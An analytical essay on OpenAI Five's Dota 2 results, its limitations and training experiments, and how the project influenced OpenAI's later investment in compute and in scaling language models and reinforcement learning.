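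Neither percentage is a good measure of play at the top, since most of the teams were far below professional level. The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. In all, 29 teams won 42 games, and the winning players had an average rating of 6,500.

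One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of the human total. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* described its method:

- The players avoided team fights, where the program was strongest, and attacked buildings in separate lanes.
- They killed the program's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them.
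- They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack a building and escape.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the program's ancient was exposed they destroyed it quickly, because the program was slow to defend it.

Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on handwritten bots. That seems right, because this plan took skill and coordination. But OpenAI had set up the Arena to learn whether anyone could beat the program reliably, and within four days one team could. The plan resembles the one that visitors found against the one-on-one bot in 2017, when they led its creeps away from the fight. In both cases the agent had trained against copies of itself, which had no habit of avoiding it.

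Brockman thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility with more training, but said that training would not fix the weakness of the scripted parts. The agent could not have learned much from its games against humans. The developers had frozen the model before the event, and one of them said during the Arena that all the games so far came to less data than about a minute of ordinary training.

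Visitors also played on the same side as the program in more than 34,000 games. OpenAI had trained it only with copies of itself as teammates and was surprised that it could play with people. The commentator Sheever said that one of her computer-controlled teammates had given his life for her. OpenAI's evidence for cooperation was mostly such reports. OpenAI did not compare how often people won with these teammates and with human ones.

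### Seventeen heroes and 217 milliseconds

OpenAI Five played only part of Dota, which is the main objection to Berner and colleagues' description of its play as superhuman. The game had 117 heroes at the time, and the program could use 17. A player in nadipity's thread calculated that 17 heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, while 117 make 167,549,733, so the program had mastered 0.0037% of the possible teams. OpenAI also removed the illusion rune and three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon) because they let a player control several units at once, which would have complicated the software.

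The percentage exaggerates the gap, since an agent that has learned to play a hero in one team can use much of that skill in another. But new heroes bring new spells and new ways to win, and the program's method of choosing heroes would not have worked with all 117. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, few enough to evaluate each one in advance, while 117 allow about 2 × 10¹⁶.

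OpenAI replied that adding more heroes would mostly take more training. Berner and colleagues tested this by training agents on pools of different sizes and comparing their early progress. With 80 heroes, training went at about 0.8 times the speed it did with 17. The paper gives this as 20% more training time, but the correct figure is 25%, since 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25. More importantly, the team tested every agent in games that used only the smallest pool, which had five heroes. This was a fair way to compare the runs, but it measured how much the extra heroes interfered with learning those five, not how well the 80-hero agent played the other 75.

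OpenAI had less success adding heroes to the full-size agent. After The International it spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25. With the new heroes, the agent reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small, that its method of choosing opponents needed work, or that the new heroes needed more training time. In nadipity's thread, a developer said the team had not fully validated its theory that skills would carry over to new heroes. Ye and colleagues at Tencent later got further with a similar game, Honor of Kings. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system they trained on 40 heroes, still short of the full roster.

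Other critics thought the program had unfair advantages. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts that an article on the website Motherboard called them "basically cheating" and compared the program to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". The program read data straight from the game, so all five heroes knew at once about anything that any of them could see. The fog of war still applied to it, contrary to The Register's claim that it could see the whole map. The developers replied that the data were also incomplete. For example, the program could not see the area covered by Shrapnel, a spell that damages anyone standing in it, so its heroes would walk in and leave only when they started to get hurt.

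OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds. It received new information every four frames, and the game kept running while the network worked out a response, so an action came five to eight frames after the event that prompted it, or 6.5 frames on average at 30 frames a second. Berner and colleagues compared its reaction time with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and acknowledged that people are probably slower during a game of Dota.

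The averages are close, but Mike Cook, an AI researcher also cited in *Leveling the Playing Field*, noticed that the program could interrupt spells and combine its heroes' attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. nadipity thought this was due more to surprise than to speed. People react more slowly when an enemy appears unexpectedly, while the program always takes the same time. When both sides were waiting for something, such as a power-up, the human almost always got to it first.

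This advantage probably helped most in team fights, the program's main strength. It is unlikely to explain the whole record, since the program also won long games against professionals by managing its gold and choosing its fights. "Superhuman" reasonably describes how it played the 17-hero game against teams that had not practised against it, but nobody had tested whether the description held for the full game of Dota 2.

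### Larger batches saved time and cost compute

The matches could not show which parts of the training system mattered, and full-size runs cost too much to repeat with different settings. Berner and colleagues therefore ran small experiments of about a week each. The standard version, or baseline, used 64 optimizers and a batch size of 122,880 time steps, an eighth of Rerun's. They changed one thing at a time and generally tried each setting only once. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, which gave them an idea of how much was chance. They measured progress by

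speedup = (policy versions the baseline needed to reach a given TrueSkill) / (policy versions the altered run needed).

The highest TrueSkill they used for this was 175. The agent that beat OG had 254.

Increasing the batch size eightfold, to the size Rerun used, let training reach TrueSkill 175 about 2.5 times faster. It also took about eight times as many machines of nearly every kind, because the team had to produce the additional games as well as learn from them. Reaching the same skill therefore took about 3.2 times as much compute (8 / 2.5), but the team could expect to do in two months what would have taken five with the smaller batch. A larger batch averages over more games, so chance affects each update less, but the benefit shrinks once the average is already fairly accurate.

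Berner and colleagues had hoped that a batch eight times larger would make training eight times faster, so that the total compute would stay the same. They thought this might still happen later in training, when further improvement is harder. The speedup did grow between TrueSkill 100 and 175, but no run was long enough to show whether it would reach eightfold. They also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have limited the benefit of larger batches.

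### Why the data had to be fresh

The effects of old data surprised the team more. PPO learns from games played by a recent version of the policy. If the policy has changed a lot since then, the data show the results of behavior the agent no longer follows. Staleness measures this gap in policy versions. If version 100 played a stretch of the game and the optimizers are now training version 108, the staleness is 8.

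At first, rollout machines sent their data only when a game was over. By then some of it was hours old and thousands of updates out of date, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. The final system sent much shorter stretches of play and aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1. To measure the effect of staleness, Berner and colleagues held data in a queue before passing it on. A staleness of about 8, which meant a delay of only a few minutes, slowed learning markedly.

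Waiting for perfectly fresh data was not worthwhile either. In one run, the team used only data from the agent's current version and used each sample at most once. This agent learned about as much per update as the baseline, but took almost three times as long to reach TrueSkill 150.

Sample reuse had a similar effect. Sample reuse is the rate at which the optimizers use data divided by the rate at which new data arrive, so a value of 2 means that each piece is used twice on average. The team raised it by removing rollout machines and the GPUs that chose actions for them. Reusing data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. At the highest level, about 6.3, the agent stalled below TrueSkill 75, well below the handwritten bot's rating. Removing machines also reduced the number of games played at once, so less varied data may have caused some of the effect.

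Producing more data than the optimizers could use helped slightly. The optimizers picked samples at random, so even with an average of one use each, some samples came up several times and others never did. (With purely random picks, about 37% would go unused and 26% would come up at least twice.)

Berner and colleagues concluded that the quality of the data mattered even more than the amount of compute. The two are hard to separate, though, because producing fresh data also took compute. The machines that played the games and chose the actions accounted for about 60% of the cost of the main run. Halving their number would cut the daily cost by about 30%, but if training then took twice as long, the total cost would rise by about 40%.

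The penalties may have been smaller later in training. Rerun's learning rate eventually fell to a tenth of its starting value, so successive versions of the policy probably differed less, and a delay of eight versions may have mattered less. OpenAI Five did not always meet the team's standard. Its sample reuse varied between 0.8 and 2.7 as the relative speeds of the machines changed, so it spent some of its training in the range that had halved the speed of the small runs.

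### How far ahead the agent looked

A reward that arrives n time steps from now counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Berner and colleagues multiplied this by T, the length of a time step, to get the agent's horizon in seconds:

H = T / (1 − γ).

With T = 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.99926, the horizon is about three minutes, so a reward three minutes away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. With a horizon of 12 minutes, the same reward would count 78% as much.

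The team started with an agent that was already skilled, because beginners have little use for long plans. It had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, and they continued its training with several different horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often against the starting version, up to the longest horizon tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. The team took this as evidence that the agent could connect its actions with rewards that far in the future.

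That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't mean that the agent made 12-minute plans. When the developers trained extra outputs to predict which buildings each hero would help destroy, they found signs that the agent committed to targets 60 to 90 seconds ahead. The gains from the longest horizons may not have mattered much either, since OpenAI Five finished with a 14-minute horizon and Rerun surpassed it with a six-minute horizon.

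The agent with the longest horizon, one hour, received a reward only for winning or losing and reached TrueSkill 155. It played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights later in the game, closer to when it received the reward. Berner and colleagues compared it with a baseline that had the usual shaped reward and a horizon of 180 seconds, so the two runs differed in both reward and horizon. The experiment ended with the agent about 100 points below the one that beat OG, and it is unknown whether an agent rewarded only for winning or losing could have closed that gap.

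## How the project shaped OpenAI's bets on scale, 2017 to 2026

Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Elon Musk in a February 2016 email that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computing clusters played "a less important role". In July 2017 he told Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and a major donor, that he wanted to expand the laboratory from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Both emails appear in a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against Musk, who was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

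### What OpenAI asked for in 2017

Dota was part of what had changed. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever reported that every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 CPU cores, that adding more improved performance, and that the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. On 12 July he estimated that expanding to 5,000 GPUs would cost no more than $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He expected impressive results from Dota and from a robot hand that was learning to solve a Rubik's cube. But most of his evidence that hardware determined how fast AI advanced came from other projects. Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to find a good design for an image classifier, and Facebook had trained one on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency.

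In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs for the Dota project, according to GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Accounts of Nadella's answer differ. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers wrote that "Nadella agreed" to provide discounted compute. But according to GeekWire, Musk wrote in an email after the call that Nadella had promised only to discuss the idea with his cloud team. The filing is one side's version of events, and what happened next fits the email better.

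In August, after the one-on-one bot beat Dendi, OpenAI's other co-chair, Sam Altman, asked Nadella for a partnership on the five-player game. He estimated that the compute would cost about $300 million at list prices for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's executives calculated that the company would lose about $150 million and declined. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, whose team liked the idea but would not cover the $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits he wanted. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google instead.

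OpenAI already had a discount on Microsoft compute, paying $0.24 per GPU hour when the list price was $1.15. The discount came from a 2016 deal, so it isn't evidence of what Musk's phone call achieved.

The $300 million request also shows how rough OpenAI's estimate was. At $1.15 an hour, the money would have paid for about 30,000 GPUs running for a year. The system that beat amateur teams the following June used 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, and the project never used more than 1,536 optimizers. Altman's figure presumably included CPUs too, but it still looks far larger than the project turned out to need.

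### From a shortage of GPUs to a for-profit company

On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's request, Brockman met Musk to discuss merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between, that Musk had told them to do what they needed to about GPUs. The conversation then moved to whether a nonprofit was still the right structure. A week later Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018. On the night the bot beat Dendi, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

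The negotiations collapsed in September because Musk wanted more control than the others would give him, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, a month before the match with OG. The emails suggest that the Dota experiments helped convince the founders that they needed far more compute, and that the project's first public success gave them an occasion to act. Competition with Google and the hope of owning better chips also motivated them.

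OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it did so to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. Its timeline dates the realization about compute to "early 2017", but the supporting emails are from June and July. Even if the realization came that summer, it came before the bot beat any professional in public. The founders' belief in scale therefore can't have come from the victory over the world champions two years later, though that victory may have strengthened it.

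### Testing Brockman's account

Brockman told Collison in 2025 that OpenAI first saw existing methods keep improving with more compute in its Dota work, and that it had not set out to prove this idea, known as the scaling hypothesis. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who led the machine-learning side of the project, started training a small agent on 16 cores and then moved to 32. Brockman recalled that every week he came back to find they had doubled the number again and got "2x performance". According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), he gave much the same account in court in 2026 and added that the team had expected the gains to fade, but they never did.

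Weekly doublings in the spring of 2017 could have produced the figure in Sutskever's June email, since going from 16 cores to about 1,000 takes six doublings. That pace can't have lasted long, because the team went from roughly 1,000 cores in June 2017 to 128,000 in June 2018, which is seven doublings in a year, or one about every seven weeks.

"2x performance" is harder to check because nobody has said what it means for a Dota player to be twice as good. One possible meaning is winning two games for every one lost. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones found that agents trained to play Hex won at about that rate against opponents with half their compute. Dota agents sometimes improved much faster than that. Rerun's TrueSkill rose from 210 on day 13 to 245 on day 33, a gap large enough that the later version should win nearly every game, although it had used only two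 and a half times the compute.

But Rerun got its extra compute by training for longer on the same machines, whereas Brockman was talking about adding machines. The return from adding machines was clearly less than proportional, since a batch eight times larger made training only about 2.5 times faster. Berner and colleagues also fitted no formula that would have let OpenAI predict the results of a larger run. The project showed that more compute kept helping, but not how much the next doubling would help.

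Brockman was a defendant when he testified, and in both of his accounts he was recalling events from eight or nine years earlier, so the best support for him comes from messages written at the time. These include Sutskever's June 2017 email and a message Zilis sent Musk in April 2018 after talking to Altman. She wrote that the Dota bot's sharp improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would arrive sooner than they had thought. The trial did not settle the history. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late.

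### The other reasons to bet on scale

OpenAI had evidence from language at about the same time. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz (who had written the rule-based Dota bot) and Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive, although the training used no sentiment labels. The result pointed toward training on huge amounts of ordinary text, an idea that could not have come from Dota because a self-play agent generates its own data.

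In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs across the field had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000 times. Their chart included the one-on-one Dota bot, but DeepMind's Go programs had used more compute. By then, people at OpenAI could cite other laboratories' results as a reason to buy more hardware.

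The clearest technical link between Dota and the later language models is a paper about batch size. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and the OpenAI Dota Team published *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* in December 2018. They wanted to know why some tasks could use batches of millions of examples when others gained nothing beyond a few thousand. Their answer was that it depends on how much the examples disagree about which way to change the network. If they disagree a lot, averaging over more of them gives a much better update. McCandlish and colleagues described the trade-off with

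(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1,

where S is the number of updates needed to reach some level of skill, E is the number of examples, and S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. A team willing to make twice the minimum number of updates needs twice the minimum amount of data. If it is in a hurry and wants to make only 1.25 times the minimum number of updates, it needs five times the minimum data. The batch size at which both ratios equal 2 is called the critical batch size, and going far beyond it mostly wastes data.

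This explains why making the batch eight times as large did not make Dota training eight times as fast. If the formula held in that experiment, the critical batch size for training up to TrueSkill 175 was very roughly 270,000 time steps. The smaller batch of 122,880 was below this value, and the larger one of 983,040 was well above it. McCandlish and colleagues also found that the critical size grows as a network improves, which supports the Dota team's hope that large batches would speed up training more at later stages.

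Kaplan, McCandlish and others then used the critical batch size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as compute C increased, in proportion to

C^(−0.05).

Doubling the compute thus cuts the error by about 3.4%, which sounds like much less than "2x performance". But the pattern let OpenAI estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it, which it could never do with Dota. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already reported similar curves for language, speech and images in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017).

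Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most extra compute to train larger networks. The Dota team had used its compute mostly to train a fairly small network on more games. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as OpenAI Five, and its designers had already seen performance rise steadily across four model sizes.

OpenAI's managers were planning to move on from the kind of training used for Dota before the match with OG. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that after a final tournament they would "call model-free RL complete". A model-free agent learns what to do without learning to predict how the game will respond. Part of the team would then return to one-on-one Dota with an agent that did make such predictions. In the same email Altman reported fast progress on language.

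OpenAI's language work also attracted Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019. Nadella said in a deposition that he and his technology chief, Kevin Scott, decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives, according to GeekWire. Scott had been unimpressed in early 2018, when Dota was OpenAI's best-known work, and complained that the laboratory was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

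Brockman's claim is partly right. Dota was probably the first project in which OpenAI's staff saw one of their own systems get steadily better as they added hardware, and it helped persuade them to seek far more money. But OpenAI chose to put that money into ever larger language models because of GPT-2 and the scaling laws.

### OpenAI Five beside the GPT models

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports the compute used to train GPT-3, and *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports the compute used for a later round of training.

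| Training run | Compute, in PFLOP/s-days | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, up to the OG match (2019) | 770 | 159 million |
| Rerun (2019) | 150 | 159 million |
| Small version of GPT-3 (2020) | 27.5 | 1.3 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3,640 | 175 billion |
| Reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-3 (2022) | 60 | 175 billion |

The figure for GPT-3 can be checked from its size and training data. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which is about 3,640 PFLOP/s-days.

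GPT-3 therefore used 4.7 times as much compute as OpenAI Five. The difference in cost was probably smaller, because the figure of 770 for OpenAI Five leaves out the machines that played the games, which GPT-3 didn't need. The small version of GPT-3, which is about the size of GPT-2, used less than 4% of OpenAI Five's compute, so in early 2019 Dota was very likely a much larger training run than any language model at OpenAI. At that point, most of what the company knew about keeping thousands of machines working on one network came from Dota.

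### What became of the code, the algorithm and the people

OpenAI's robotics team almost immediately reused Rapid, the Dota training system. For *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), they used it to train a simulated hand to turn a block to a requested position. Training took about 50 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs, and the resulting policy then worked on a real hand. The 2019 Rubik's cube project used the same system at a larger scale, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. This robotics work ended when OpenAI closed the team, which it confirmed in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said it closed because progress was faster in fields with plenty of data.

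PPO stayed in use longer. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People compared pieces of text written by GPT-2, and a second network learned to predict their preferences. PPO trained GPT-2 to write text that the second network scored highly. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, and OpenAI used it again for ChatGPT in 2022. The Dota project had shown that PPO could work in very large training runs, but that isn't needed to explain the choice, since PPO was already OpenAI's default before the five-player project began.

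Reinforcement learning from human feedback needed little compute, however. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 PFLOP/s-days for it, about 8% as much as OpenAI Five, on a network 1,100 times larger. For several years, OpenAI scaled up text prediction and used reinforcement learning as a short final step.

The most important thing that carried over from Dota may be the people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names Pachocki as overall lead for the model's main training run and Sidor as deputy lead for optimization. Christopher Berner, first author of the Dota paper, led the supercomputing work, and Brockman led infrastructure. Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024. He and Sidor were then among the leaders of o1, the model with which OpenAI returned to large-scale reinforcement learning that September. The model wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, and training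 rewarded the reasoning that led to good answers. It is reasonable to think their experience with Dota helped, but the credits can't show how much, and many people with no part in Dota worked on both models.

### What is now known about scaling reinforcement learning

OpenAI returned to Dota to look for the kind of formula the original project had lacked. Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman published the results in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Tang had worked on OpenAI Five and Schulman had invented PPO. The researchers had difficulty because a game score can stay flat for a long time and then jump when the agent discovers a trick, whereas a language model's error falls smoothly. "2x performance" is so vague for the same reason.

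They got around this by measuring skill in units of compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the smallest amount of compute with which any model in the same family could reach its score. If the cheapest way to reach some TrueSkill rating takes 10 units of compute, every agent with that rating has an intrinsic performance of 10, even if it took 50 units to train. Across several simple video games and a one-on-one version of Dota, they found that intrinsic performance I followed

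I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where N is the size of the network, E is the amount of play, and the other letters stand for constants that depend on the game. When the network is too small, the first term dominates and more games hardly help. When there are too few games, a larger network hardly helps. The best size for the network therefore grows steadily with the budget, as it does for language models.

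On this scale, an agent trained in the most efficient way doubles its performance whenever its compute doubles. Brockman's rule therefore holds exactly, but only because of how the scale defines performance. The formula is mainly useful for dividing a compute budget between a larger network and more play, and it doesn't predict how many more matches the agent will win.

Reinforcement learning for language models seems to behave differently. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on the question for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that a model's success rate R on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve,

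R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose that a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. At C_mid it solves 40% of the problems. Twice that compute takes it to about 47%, and another doubling to 52%.

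Some changes to the method raised the limit on the model's performance, while others only helped the model approach that limit sooner. A method that looked best in a short run could therefore do worse than others in a long one. Khatri and colleagues combined the choices that held up in longer runs, and correctly predicted the course of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. Their method also worked with data from a model eight updates old, about the same delay that had noticeably slowed the Dota agents' learning, so reinforcement learning does not always need very fresh data.

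The ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' curves fit badly with Brockman's memory that the gains never petered out, but each curve describes one base model trained with one method on one kind of problem, and a stronger base model can have a higher ceiling. In Dota, the opponents improved along with the agent, so it did not run out of problems hard enough to learn from. Even so, the original OpenAI Five plateaued at a level that Rerun passed with a fifth of the compute.

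OpenAI has kept increasing the compute it uses for training. When it released its o3 reasoning model in April 2025, it reported that it had used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as before and still saw clear gains, as it had when scaling up the GPT models. In September 2026 Brockman said that Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, came from the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 65 times the number of optimizers in OpenAI Five at its largest. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he declined to discuss the model's internal details, so it is unclear how much of that compute went into reinforcement learning.

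Brockman also testified that OpenAI's computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). Much of that increase pays for answering questions from more than a billion users, an expense the Dota project never had.
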